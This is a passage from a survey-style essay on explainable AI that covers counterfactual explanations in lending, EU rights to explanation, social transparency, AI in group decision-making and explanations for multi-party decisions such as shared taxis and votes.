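"Direction" means whether a factor raised or lowered the predicted risk. The patient texts did much worse on this than the other two, and worse than a single prompt that asked for a text for patients, which reached 99%. Some of the patient texts may have left the direction vague rather than reversed it, but patients, the audience least able to notice a mistake, still got the least faithful text. The judges nonetheless ranked these texts first for patients, so their preferences are poor evidence of faithfulness. The patient texts also required about twelve years of schooling on a standard readability formula, so they were not especially simple.

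XstrAI deliberately moves factors a patient could change, such as weight, up the list and factors such as age down. The researchers consider this legitimate, and a patient may well find the new order more useful. But a Shapley value does not show what would happen if the patient lost weight. The reviewer has instructions to reject treatment advice, yet a patient who sees weight at the top of the list may take that as advice.

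The survey was too small to establish much, and the patient group consisted of lay participants who rated texts about someone else. Each group saw only its own version, and nobody took a comprehension test. Still, the ratings suggest that a text can be clear without seeming trustworthy or useful.

Patients may also want a different type of explanation, which rewording Shapley values cannot provide. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news article about a study with clinical scenarios, reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. A model that has learned only correlations cannot itself provide causes or mechanisms, as with the link between asthma and survival from pneumonia. It can provide counterfactuals,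 but people's satisfaction with them does not show that they understand or can use them.

### Counterfactuals as advice

A counterfactual explanation seems ideal for a refused applicant because it is short and suggests what to do. *Imaginative Thought* gives the example of a bank customer who is told that a request for $2,000 less would have succeeded. The customer can then ask for the smaller loan, if it is enough. Researchers have developed several hundred algorithms for generating such explanations, according to the paper.

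Most advice is harder to follow without changing something else. For example, under the points table described earlier, an applicant with a missed payment and debts above half of annual income starts with 20 points and gets 25 for the missed payment and 15 for the debts, for a total of 60. The lender truthfully explains that it would have approved the loan if the debts had been lower relative to income, since the total would have been 45. The applicant finds a better-paid job, which brings the debts below half of income, and applies again. But the new job adds 10 points, so the total is 55, and the lender refuses again.

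The counterfactual was true because it changed one entry and kept the others fixed, which the applicant could not do. Advice can also go out of date. If the advice is to spend a year in the current job, the lender may have retrained its model by then, and the counterfactual does not oblige the lender to honour the old result. A lender that wants applicants to act on its explanations could promise to apply the same rule for a certain period, but it would then have to accept some applicants whom its newer model classifies as too risky.

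The best advice may also be useless for an appeal. The applicant with a missed payment and a new job would have been approved with either a year in the job or a clean payment record. A program that selects for usefulness would probably suggest the year in the job, because the applicant can act on it. But if the missed payment is an error, mentioning the payment record would have shown the applicant what to challenge. XstrAI prefers factors that people can change, so it carries the same risk.

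A better letter would therefore list all the personal data that affected the score, so the applicant could look for errors. It would also suggest a change that the lender has confirmed is feasible. Such a letter would be longer, and the lender would reveal more about its model.

### When the explainer wants the decision accepted

The lender may prefer the less informative letter because appeals take up staff time, and an applicant who has learned about the missed payment is more likely to appeal than one who thinks the new job was decisive. The officer may want to end an unpleasant phone call. Neither has to lie, because they can usually choose from several true explanations.

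Doctors also have their own interests, such as avoiding malpractice claims. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), an interview study, notes that extra tests and referrals can give doctors some protection against these claims. It argues that researchers have paid little attention to how legal risk affects what doctors want to know from an AI system. A doctor who worries about being sued might prefer an explanation that would justify the decision in a medical record, even if another one would help the patient more.

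In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced an experiment on how explanations affect people who receive an unfavourable decision. The ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked in general, a second how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, the intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with the general one and 4.33 with the specific one. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one.

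The researchers see their results mainly as good news for courts. They found that explanations increased trust by making the process seem fairer, and that feeling respected accounted for most of the effect. This is plausible, and courts should treat people with respect in any case. But the general explanation reduced people's intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one, even though knowing how an AI works in general gives them very little information about whether the court decided their case correctly.

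Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal without an explanation. The lender would then receive 40 unfounded appeals and 10 justified ones. If explanations reduce the appeal rate to 40% in both groups, those numbers fall to 32 and 8. The lender has ten fewer appeals, but two of the people it wrongly refused no longer appeal. An explanation that helped people judge their own case would reduce unfounded appeals and increase justified ones.

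The press release gives only overall averages, which fit either pattern. To tell which occurred, researchers would have to include rulings with errors and report the intention to appeal separately for them. This would also test whether the extra trust was warranted, since warranted trust should be lower when the AI has made a mistake. The participants only imagined losing a case, and people who have actually lost one may be harder to placate.

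### Can an explanation settle a dispute?

Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the conflict of interest makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for disputes. They reason that a model represents the world only coarsely and incompletely, which limits the reasons an explanation can give. Even for what the model does represent, no single explanation is the correct one. A company that wants to protect a decision can therefore pick an explanation that neither the affected person nor an examiner can contest. They add that the company can do this without building its model to deceive a particular explanation method.

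Suppose the lender's model also uses the default rate in the applicant's neighbourhood, which might disadvantage an ethnic minority. The model adds 2 points for each percentage point of that rate and 1 point for each $1,000 of debt. The applicant owes $15,000 and lives in a neighbourhood with a 12% default rate. In a linear model with independent inputs, each input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so it depends on which group of people the lender averages over.

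| Comparison group | Average default rate | Average debt | Neighbourhood | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 5% | $10,000 | +14 | +5 |
| Borrowers in the same city | 11% | $8,000 | +2 | +7 |

With the second comparison group, the lender can truthfully name debts as the main reason for the high score. An applicant who doubts this can recalculate the numbers and will find them correct. Any discrimination by the model remains, because the model is the same in both rows.

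An examiner can check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered application. This prevents false counterfactuals, but it doesn't stop true ones from being used selectively, as in the letter that mentioned only the new job.

A regulator could also fix the explanation method in advance, including the comparison group and the number of reasons to disclose. The lender could not then choose the most convenient explanation for each case. This seems an improvement, although the lender could still adapt its model to look harmless under the official method. Another option is for the lender to use an interpretable model such as the points table. Its letter could still mention only one of several reasons, but anyone with access to the table could redo the sum and find the others.

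An examiner with access to the model does not have to rely on the lender's explanation, and could instead change the applicant's neighbourhood, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score falls. This test would settle the dispute, and the explanation would help only by giving the applicant a reason to complain. The argument by Bordt and colleagues is therefore convincing when the lender alone chooses the explanation and nobody else can check it. It is much less convincing if someone independent can run the model, which European law now partly provides for.

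### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has consented. In these two cases, Article 22(3) lets the person ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, partly because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding.

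The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. In 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by telling CK little more than that certain data about her had received "equal weighting".

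The agency still provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna would not enforce the decision. When CK challenged this, another Austrian court noticed that the information she had received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had led to the refusal. A court-appointed expert thought that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that get the same value. The expert also thought that the agency should give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

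The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision works and of its result. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so a merely plausible explanation would not be enough. Its main purpose is to let the person express a view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would also be insufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible, so on this point the court asked for something simpler than the expert's list.

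The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. But the person must also be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how, and a letter that mentioned only the new job would hardly explain that.

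A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give them to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law had done. This outside review partly answers Bordt and colleagues, since somebody other than the company can now look at the protected information. CK, for example, could not have discovered from the agency's information alone that it was wrong. However, the authority or court needs the skills and time to check a model, and it still has to decide which of several accurate explanations the person should get.

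The right under Article 15 mainly concerns solely automated decisions. A lender could argue that the right does not apply because its loan officer makes the decision, so having an officer to protect applicants could leave them without an explanation. The Court of Justice limited this argument in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (2023). It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. A lender whose officers often override the model would have a stronger argument.

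Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some of the remaining cases. It applies to decisions an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, so it can apply even if an officer makes the final decision. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. They have this right only if they consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if other EU law does not already provide the same right. Most medical AI counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device, a category Article 86 does not cover, so patients usually cannot rely on it.

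Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. Applicants who want to use Article 86 may therefore need to check the timetable in the current version of the Act.

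## Groups and organisations that share one system

A lender with fifty loan officers would normally give all of them the same model. Suppose the model gives ski instructors poor scores because it treats every summer as a loss of income. Several officers have noticed this and routinely override the score, but an officer who started last week sees only the score and a list of Shapley values. Even if the list is completely faithful to the model, the new officer can't learn from it that experienced colleagues override the score in such cases.

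For large loans, the lender might have a committee discuss the application and the score. An explanation could then affect the discussion as well as each member's opinion, for instance if one member quotes it to silence another.

### Showing what colleagues did with the advice

*Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting the new officer see what other users have done, which it calls social transparency. Next to each recommendation, the system shows who did what with earlier recommendations, when, and why. These four items came from workshops where 21 people from technology companies sketched what they would want to know about other users.

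The team then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or developed AI systems. Eight were salespeople, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare. Each interviewee played a salesperson who has to offer a client a price for some software:

1. The interviewee saw the AI's recommended price of $100 and the factors behind it, such as the cost price and sales targets. They then named their own price and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.
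2. A summary showed how many colleagues had received the AI's recommendation in the past and how many had sold at that price. According to a later account by Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, more than 65% of the colleagues had rejected it.
3. Records of three colleagues appeared one at a time. Each gave the colleague's name, picture and job title, whether they had accepted the AI's price, whether the sale had succeeded, the date, and a comment. One colleague was Jess, a director who had sold below cost during the Covid-19 pandemic to keep a customer.
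4. The interviewee named a final price and rated their confidence again.

Twenty-six of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. The prices also moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3.

We don't know whether the new prices were better, because the client was imaginary. The interviewees may have learned something useful from their colleagues' comments, or they may have just copied them. Everyone saw the same records, so we can't tell from the interviews whether people would have become just as confident if the colleagues had been wrong.

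### What the interviewees expected, and what worried them

The interviewees expected social transparency to have effects on three levels. On the technical level, they thought a record of past recommendations and outcomes would show how well the AI performs. One said the comments had made them more confident in themselves but less trusting of the AI. Others said they would trust an AI more if colleagues they trusted had followed it, which is a good reason to trust it only if those colleagues had checked the advice.

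For an individual decision, the records can contain facts that are missing from the model's data, such as a client's budget cuts. They also make it easier to reject the model's advice. Most interviewees' employers required them to use AI systems, and contesting a recommendation often meant writing reports and waiting for a manual review. A security analyst said that people are afraid of looking foolish, and that knowing a colleague had done something similar "distributes the risk".

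At the organisational level, new employees could learn what the company tolerates. Several interviewees concluded from Jess's discount that they could sell below cost too. Auditors could trace who had decided what, and employees could find out whom to ask. Of the four items, interviewees ranked what colleagues had done and why they had done it almost equally high, well ahead of who the colleagues were and when they had acted.

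The interviewees also named four risks:

- Colleagues and managers could use the records to watch people, and employees may not want everyone to see their failures.
- People may follow the majority, a senior colleague or a friend instead of thinking for themselves.
- Three comments are easy to read, but three hundred are not, especially for a doctor in a hurry.
- Somebody has to write the comments. One interviewee said that oncologists are so short of time that it is hard to get them to give a system any feedback.

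In lending, the record would also be lopsided. If an officer overrides a refusal and approves the loan, the lender eventually learns whether the applicant repays. If the officer lets the refusal stand, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Colleagues would therefore see every override that went badly but not the wrongful refusals that officers accepted, so following the model could look safer than it is. The record can also be outdated if the lender has retrained the model since then.

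One could object that social transparency does not explain the AI. The comments are people's reasons for their own decisions and would be the same if the model reached its recommendations in a completely different way, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are faithful to the model. Ehsan and colleagues count any answer to a why-question as an explanation, including an answer to why someone should accept a recommendation. Whether the comments are called explanations matters less than keeping them separate on the screen from information about the model. An officer who reads "this applicant's income is seasonal" should know whether the model used that fact or a colleague added it.

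A bigger problem is that the evidence consists of interviews about an imagined system. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their insights are "formative instead of evaluative", meaning that they are suited to developing the idea but not to judging whether it works. Ehsan and Riedl are less careful in a later account, where they write that social transparency "helped people calibrate their trust", although the interviewees had only looked at a mock-up and said that it would. To test this, researchers would have to give employees a working system, include the records for only some of them, and see who makes better decisions, particularly when the earlier colleagues were wrong.

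### Four problems for groups

Unlike loan officers who read one another's comments but decide alone, the members of a committee have to agree, or at least vote. Naiseh and colleagues discuss four problems with using explanations in such groups.

First, the members differ in expertise, influence and attitudes to AI. An explanation simple enough for the least experienced member may be too vague for a specialist. Naiseh and colleagues suggest offering explanations in several formats, but the committee then has to work out that a chart and a paragraph describe the same result.

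Groups can also amplify biases. In groupthink, people value agreement so highly that they ignore objections, and they may accept an AI's recommendation without examining the explanation. Equality bias is the tendency to give everyone's opinion the same weight, however much they know. Naiseh and colleagues worry that a medical specialist might play down their own knowledge and defer to the AI. They suggest showing the group several explanations, pointing out uncertainty, and asking one member to argue against the emerging consensus. However, if the group sees several explanations, each member could choose the one that supports their side.

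The third problem is trust among the members. If they regard an explanation as more objective than human judgement, a member who disagrees with it may lose standing. For example, an officer might argue for approving a loan because the missed payment in the records is a mistake. If the missed payment then appears in the explanation as the main factor, the officer may seem to be wrong, although the explanation is based on the same mistaken record.

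To evaluate explanations for groups, researchers have to observe how an explanation spreads through the group and how members settle conflicts, as well as testing each person separately. Two committees could get the same average score on a test of understanding even if, in one of them, the only member who understood the model never spoke.

### Discussing whether to use a system at all

Groups sometimes have to decide whether an institution should use an AI system. In the focus-group study *Better Together?*, Timothée Schmude and colleagues asked 43 people to make this decision about an algorithm that the Austrian employment agency had planned to use. The algorithm predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work from their age, education, nationality, work history and other data, and counsellors would have used the scores to decide what support each person should get. The agency put the project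 on hold in 2021 after objections about privacy.

Twelve people worked alone, and the other 31 worked in eight groups of three to five. Some groups consisted of people such an algorithm might score. Everyone could consult 36 short question-and-answer explanations of the data, the details of the system, how counsellors would use it, and its context. The algorithm was a logistic regression, so its weights would have been fairly easy to read, but they would not have shown that counsellors could change a score only if they gave a reason.

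The people who worked alone did better on the tasks and studied the explanations in more depth, but they missed having someone to talk to. The groups used the explanations to reach a shared understanding and to find arguments for and against the algorithm. For a public decision, a good range of arguments may be worth some loss of detail. Because everyone had the explanations, we cannot tell from the study whether the groups would have found fewer arguments without them.

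### Groups and individuals with the same prediction

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of advice without an explanation. Participants read short profiles of real defendants, saw whether COMPAS predicted that each would reoffend within two years, and made their own prediction. Ninety-three people decided alone. Another 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, and each group had to agree on a prediction in a chat room. Everyone practised first and learned how often COMPAS had been right on the practice cases.

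| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreed with COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% |
| Rejected a correct prediction | 37% | 24% |
| Followed a wrong prediction | 53% | 68% |

The difference in correct decisions was not significant, but the other three differences were. Groups followed COMPAS more often, whether its predictions were right or wrong. Its predictions were right for only 57% of the defendants in the pool, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

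Majority voting alone could explain a small part of the increase. If three people each agree with COMPAS 60% of the time, independently of one another, a majority will agree with it about 65% of the time. The rest is probably related to the discussion. The first message in each chat stated the COMPAS prediction, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Others used the prediction to break a tie. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine".

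The groups were fairer on one measure, the difference in accuracy between Black and white defendants. Individuals were right about 48% of Black defendants and 62% of white defendants, while groups were right about 57% and 59%. This was the only one of seven fairness measures on which groups and individuals differed significantly, so the result could be due to chance. A field experiment in child protection, also called *Better Together?* (2025), gives it weak support. It found that an algorithm improved equity more in larger teams, but it did not compare teams with individuals.

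Group members also gave themselves less credit for correct decisions than individuals did, and gave the AI more. Blame for wrong decisions did not differ significantly between groups and individuals. These results matter to an organisation that relies on a committee to take responsibility for decisions.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found instead that teams relied on AI less than individuals did. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to six teams of four. A simulated chatbot suggested an answer to each puzzle with a rationale, and 13 of its answers were correct. Discussion with other people improved performance more than the AI did.

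The two experiments differed in ways that could explain this. Natali and colleagues made everyone answer alone before seeing the AI's suggestion, whereas the other experiment showed the COMPAS prediction from the start. Teams could also check their answers to the puzzles during the discussion, which isn't possible with predictions about defendants. With only six teams, the result may also depend on who happened to be in them.

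### Separating the explanation from the advice

The rationales may also explain the difference, perhaps because the teams noticed bad arguments that individuals missed. Natali and colleagues cannot test this, because everyone who saw the chatbot's answers also saw its rationales. Chiang and colleagues cannot test it either, since nobody in their experiment saw an explanation of the COMPAS predictions.

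To find out what explanations do in groups, researchers would need four conditions: individuals and groups, each with the advice alone and with the advice plus an explanation. Suppose they found that people followed wrong advice this often (the numbers are invented):

| | Advice alone | Advice and explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 50% | 55% | +5 |
| Groups | 65% | 80% | +15 |

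Here the explanation does ten percentage points more harm to groups than to individuals. A study with data from only the middle column would find a 25-point difference between groups and individuals, and might attribute all of it to the way groups handle explanations, even though 15 of those points would be there without any explanation.

None of the group experiments in this section included all four conditions. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues varied the explanation separately from the advice, but its participants decided alone. So although we have some evidence that groups can too readily follow advice given without an explanation, we do not know whether explanations make this better or worse.

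### An AI that argues with the group

Several research teams have tried to reduce overreliance by having a language model play devil's advocate. People often play this role badly because they do not believe what they are arguing, or because they worry that the others will resent them.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) again asked groups to predict whether defendants would reoffend. This time, the members first made their own predictions, then saw an AI's prediction and discussed the case. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of the AI's training data. The AI was right about these defendants only 48% of the time, compared with 66% overall.

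One study tested four versions of a devil's advocate in groups that used an AI's predictions. The devil's advocate argued either against the AI's prediction or against the majority of the group, and it either asked questions only at the start or took part in the whole discussion. The version that argued against the AI throughout significantly improved how appropriately groups relied on the AI. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect, perhaps because a majority can already disagree with the AI, in which case arguing against the majority pushes the group towards the AI's answer.

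Groups improved mainly on defendants similar to those in the training data. The AI was much less reliable for other defendants, so the devil's advocate helped least in the cases where groups most needed to be sceptical. The groups that used the most successful version performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A company that chose a system by employees' ratings of their meetings might therefore reject the most effective one.

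A devil's advocate might also help people who disagree with their superiors. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and gave them tasks such as choosing whom to promote. In one condition, a language model regularly questioned the majority's opinion. In another, the junior could also privately send objections to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own so that the seniors could not tell where they came from.

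The model's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and people more satisfied. When the model passed on the junior's objections, juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. So hiding who disagrees does not necessarily protect that person. Lee and colleagues warn that such a system could marginalise people further by obscuring the fact that a human objects. The study examined how people experienced the discussions, not whether they made better decisions.

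An earlier paper on the same idea, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), quotes two juniors. One felt less isolated because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". The other thought that if the outcome was the same either way, it was better to save the energy and decide without AI.

The devil's advocate in these experiments gives people reasons to doubt a conclusion, rather than explaining how a model reached its output. Those reasons can be useful even if they have nothing to do with the model. They can also be wrong, since the language model has to argue against good recommendations as well as bad ones.

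### Helping the discussion without giving advice

A language model can also help a group without recommending anything. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 138 groups of three, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten attributes. All the members saw four of them, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's information favoured another candidate, so the members could identify the best one only by sharing what they knew.

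Groups often fail at such tasks because they keep discussing what everybody already knows. In two of the three conditions, a language model (GPT-5) followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate. It scored how helpful each option would be from 0 to 100, and intervened only if the highest score was above 70. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. It wrote either to the whole group or privately to individual members.

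Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, whether its messages were public or private. Groups that received public messages also shared more of their private information about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 items instead of 1.7. Groups that received private messages shared an average of 1.9, not significantly more than groups without the model.

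This is a large improvement, but some of it may be due to the way Córdova and colleagues counted correct groups. A group counted as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some groups without it may have had two members who were right and one who held out. We also cannot tell from the experiment which of the three kinds of message helped, because the model could use all of them.

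A credit committee could use such a system alongside a credit model, and the system might prompt the officer who knows about the ski instructors to speak up. But the people in the experiment were strangers who earned a bonus if they all chose correctly, so they had good reason to share what they knew. An officer who has to contradict a manager may keep quiet even after a reminder.

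## Decisions that involve several people's preferences or several AI agents

Some AI systems make decisions for several people who want different things, such as which passenger a shared taxi should drop off first. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) argues that these decisions especially need explaining. A taxi passenger doesn't know whether the system minimises travel time, the company's costs or the number of people who arrive late, whereas everyone knows roughly that a credit model is meant to predict defaults accurately. Even a passenger who knows the system's goal may not know why it made a decision, because the reason may be what another passenger wants.

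*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "vertical" from "horizontal" coordination problems. In a vertical problem, an AI system serves one principal, the person or organisation whose wishes it is supposed to carry out. In a horizontal problem, it serves several principals whose preferences should all count. The credit model is a vertical case because, although the applicant cares about the result, the model was not built to weigh the applicant's wishes against the lender's. A taxi system is a horizontal case because it is supposed to weigh the passengers' wishes against each other, so each passenger can reasonably ask what the other wanted and how much that counted.

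### The shared taxi

In the example that Kraus and colleagues use, the system suggests that Bob share a taxi with Alice. The ride will take 30 minutes and cost him $25, and the taxi will drop Alice off first, which may annoy him. The system could give him any of five explanations:

| Explanation | What Bob learns about the decision | What he learns about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's stop is on his route and adds only 5 minutes | How little the order costs him | Roughly where she is going |
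| Alice will pay $30 | She pays more than he does | Her fare |
| Dropping Bob off first would add 15 minutes to Alice's trip | What the other order would cost her | How far out of her way his stop is |
| Alice teaches at 8 am and would be late | Why time matters to her | Her job and part of her schedule |
| Sharing saves Bob $10 | Why he might want to share at all | Nothing |

Bob probably wants to know why Alice gets out first. Telling him about the $10 saving protects Alice's privacy completely but doesn't explain the order. The two travel times together explain it if the system minimises the total delay, since 5 minutes is less than 15. But if the company gives priority to whoever pays more, the real reason is Alice's fare, and if it tries to prevent late arrivals, the reason is her class. All five statements can be true at once, so Bob can't tell which one produced the decision. A faithful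 explanation would also have to state the goal, for example that the system chose the order with the smallest total delay.

Bob will see where Alice gets out, so her destination is hardly a secret from him. Telling him about her class is more sensitive, because he would know where to find her at 8 am. The explanation could mention only that the other passenger has a fixed appointment, but Bob couldn't check this.

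### The teachers' timetable

Leaving the other person out of the explanation doesn't always protect them. In a second example by Kraus and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have to teach for four hours, but not at the same time. Alice can teach between 8 am and 2 pm, and Bob between 9 am and 4 pm. Both prefer the middle of the day. The algorithm gives Alice 8 am to noon and Bob noon to 4 pm.

If each of them needs an unbroken block, no other timetable is possible, and the system could truthfully tell Bob this without mentioning Alice. But Bob knows that he could have taught from 9 am to 1 pm. If the school is open until 5 pm, that would have left the afternoon for Alice, so he can work out that she is unavailable for at least part of it. Kraus and colleagues ask, without answering, whether the system should explain Alice's limits to Bob if the two are friends, and whether it should if they have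 never met.

A group's decision can reveal its members' preferences even without an explanation. *DeepGroup* (2021) found that an algorithm could infer these preferences from the group's decisions most accurately when the members were like-minded.

### Satisfaction as the aim

Kraus and colleagues want explanations to increase people's satisfaction with the decision, while taking fairness, privacy and truthfulness into account. This aim makes sense because a shared taxi service works only if people keep using it, and some will always get less than they hoped. But people can also be satisfied with a decision because they know too little about it.

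*Explaining Ridesharing* (Zar, Hazon and Azaria, 2021) presents AXIS, a program that selects facts to make passengers happier with a shared ride. It learned from people who had chosen the explanations they thought would please a customer. In one test, 156 people rated their satisfaction with imaginary rides from 1 to 7. They were significantly more satisfied when shown AXIS's selection than when shown the cost and duration of every alternative.

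In one case, the shared ride cost $7.53, a private taxi would have cost $13.83, and public transport would have cost $2.50. AXIS reported that the ride had saved $6.30 compared with a private taxi and that public transport would have been slower. It did not mention that public transport would have cost about a third as much as the shared ride.

In theory, such omissions should not work. Suppose passengers know that the bus fare is $2, $4, $6 or $8, with equal probability. If the company doesn't mention the fare, they might guess the average, $5. The company would then gain by disclosing a fare of $6 or $8, because a higher bus fare makes the shared ride look better. Passengers should therefore take silence to mean $2 or $4, and guess $3. But then the company would disclose a $4 fare as well, and silence would mean $2. Zar and colleagues prove that a company facing fully rational passengers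 has to disclose everything, except perhaps the lowest possible price.

The success of AXIS suggests that real people don't draw this conclusion from silence. AXIS may also have helped by presenting ready-made comparisons, while the other group saw plain figures. Either way, the passenger who didn't hear about the $2.50 fare was less able to choose well next time.

Satisfaction is also a poor measure of fairness. If the taxi always drops off the highest payer first, Bob might be pleased every morning to have saved $10 and never notice that he is always last. To judge whether the system is fair, he would need to know how it treats other people over many rides. Summary figures can show this without exposing anyone. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) tested several ways of explaining how a vote had divided a city budget. Some participants saw how the benefits were spread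 across 200 simulated voters, and others saw the shares that went to each district and type of project. A taxi company could similarly publish how often passengers with low fares get out last.

### Two winners from the same votes

Votes are a good test of explanations because reasonable voting rules can disagree. Suppose nine people rank three options. Four prefer A to B to C, three prefer C to B to A, and two prefer B to C to A. A has the most first places, but B would win head-to-head votes against A by five to four and against C by six to three, and nobody ranks B last. An organiser could give a true and sensible-sounding reason for choosing either A or B.

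Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, tested automatic explanations of this kind on 465 people. Each person saw how 29 voters had ranked three brands of cereal and took the role of one of the voters. The winner was always that voter's second or third choice, and people received a smaller bonus if it was the third. Some people saw no explanation, and others saw arguments that online workers had written and selected. For the rest, a program compared the winner with the other brands on six measures, such as first places, last places and head-to-head comparisons. It kept the measures on which no other brand did better and displayed up to three of them, choosing those where the winner had the largest lead.

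People rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were and whether the winner was rightly elected. Both kinds of explanation significantly raised both ratings, closing 13% to 22% of the gap between the average without explanations and a perfect 5. The benefit was larger for people whose last choice had won. The program's explanations also significantly reduced the share of people who thought another brand should have won, but the workers' arguments did not.

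However, participants never learned the voting rule, and the researchers had picked the winners themselves. For two sets of ballots, they told some participants that one brand had won and others that a different brand had. Explanations slightly raised acceptance of the brand with the most first places, and raised acceptance of its rival more. Each result is defensible under some rule. But a group that has agreed on a rule needs explanations that lead people to accept the winner under that rule and reject any other. These explanations raised acceptance of both brands.

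### Justifying a result from agreed principles

Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, set a stricter standard. A justification in their sense consists of general principles that the audience accepts and a step-by-step argument that these principles force the result. In their simplest example, one voter ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them b, a, c. The result is a tie between a and b, and the argument goes like this:

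1. Both voters prefer a to c. An option should not win if everyone prefers another one to it, so c is out.
2. Now swap a and b on both ballots. A fair rule treats all options alike, so the winners must swap too.
3. The new ballots are the old ones with the voters exchanged. A fair rule also treats all voters alike, so the winners must stay the same.
4. Therefore either both a and b win or neither does. Something has to win, so both do.

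To find such an argument, a program assumes that the result was different and looks for applications of the principles that contradict this assumption. It then removes every application that isn't necessary for the contradiction. *Explaining the Lack of Locally Envy-Free Allocations* uses the same technique to explain why, in some cases, no way of dividing things meets a particular standard of fairness.

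Boixel and Endriss also require that at least one voting rule satisfies all the principles together. They prove that the same principles then can't justify two different results for the same ballots. A rule that satisfies the principles gives only one result for those ballots, and any justified result has to match it.

This prevents an organiser from defending two winners with the same principles, but the organiser can still choose the principles after the count. In the example with nine voters, the organiser could justify B with the principle that an option should win if it beats every other head to head, or A with the principle that the option with the most first places should win. Boixel and Endriss suggest one use that avoids this problem, in which the group ranks its principles in advance and accepts whichever result the best set of principles supports.

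A justification need not be faithful to the procedure that produced the decision. A committee could count votes with one rule and justify the result with principles that have little to do with that rule. The survey *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) lists several other methods that ignore the procedure. This may be acceptable for a vote, because people mostly want to know whether the result is right by their own standards, and anyone with the ballots can check each step of the justification. But the organisers then have to publish the ballots, and if there are only two voters, each can identify the other's ballot even with the names removed.

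It is less clear how convincing people find these arguments. Endriss (2024) says in the lecture slides *Explainability in Social Choice* that nobody really knows yet what makes such an explanation good.

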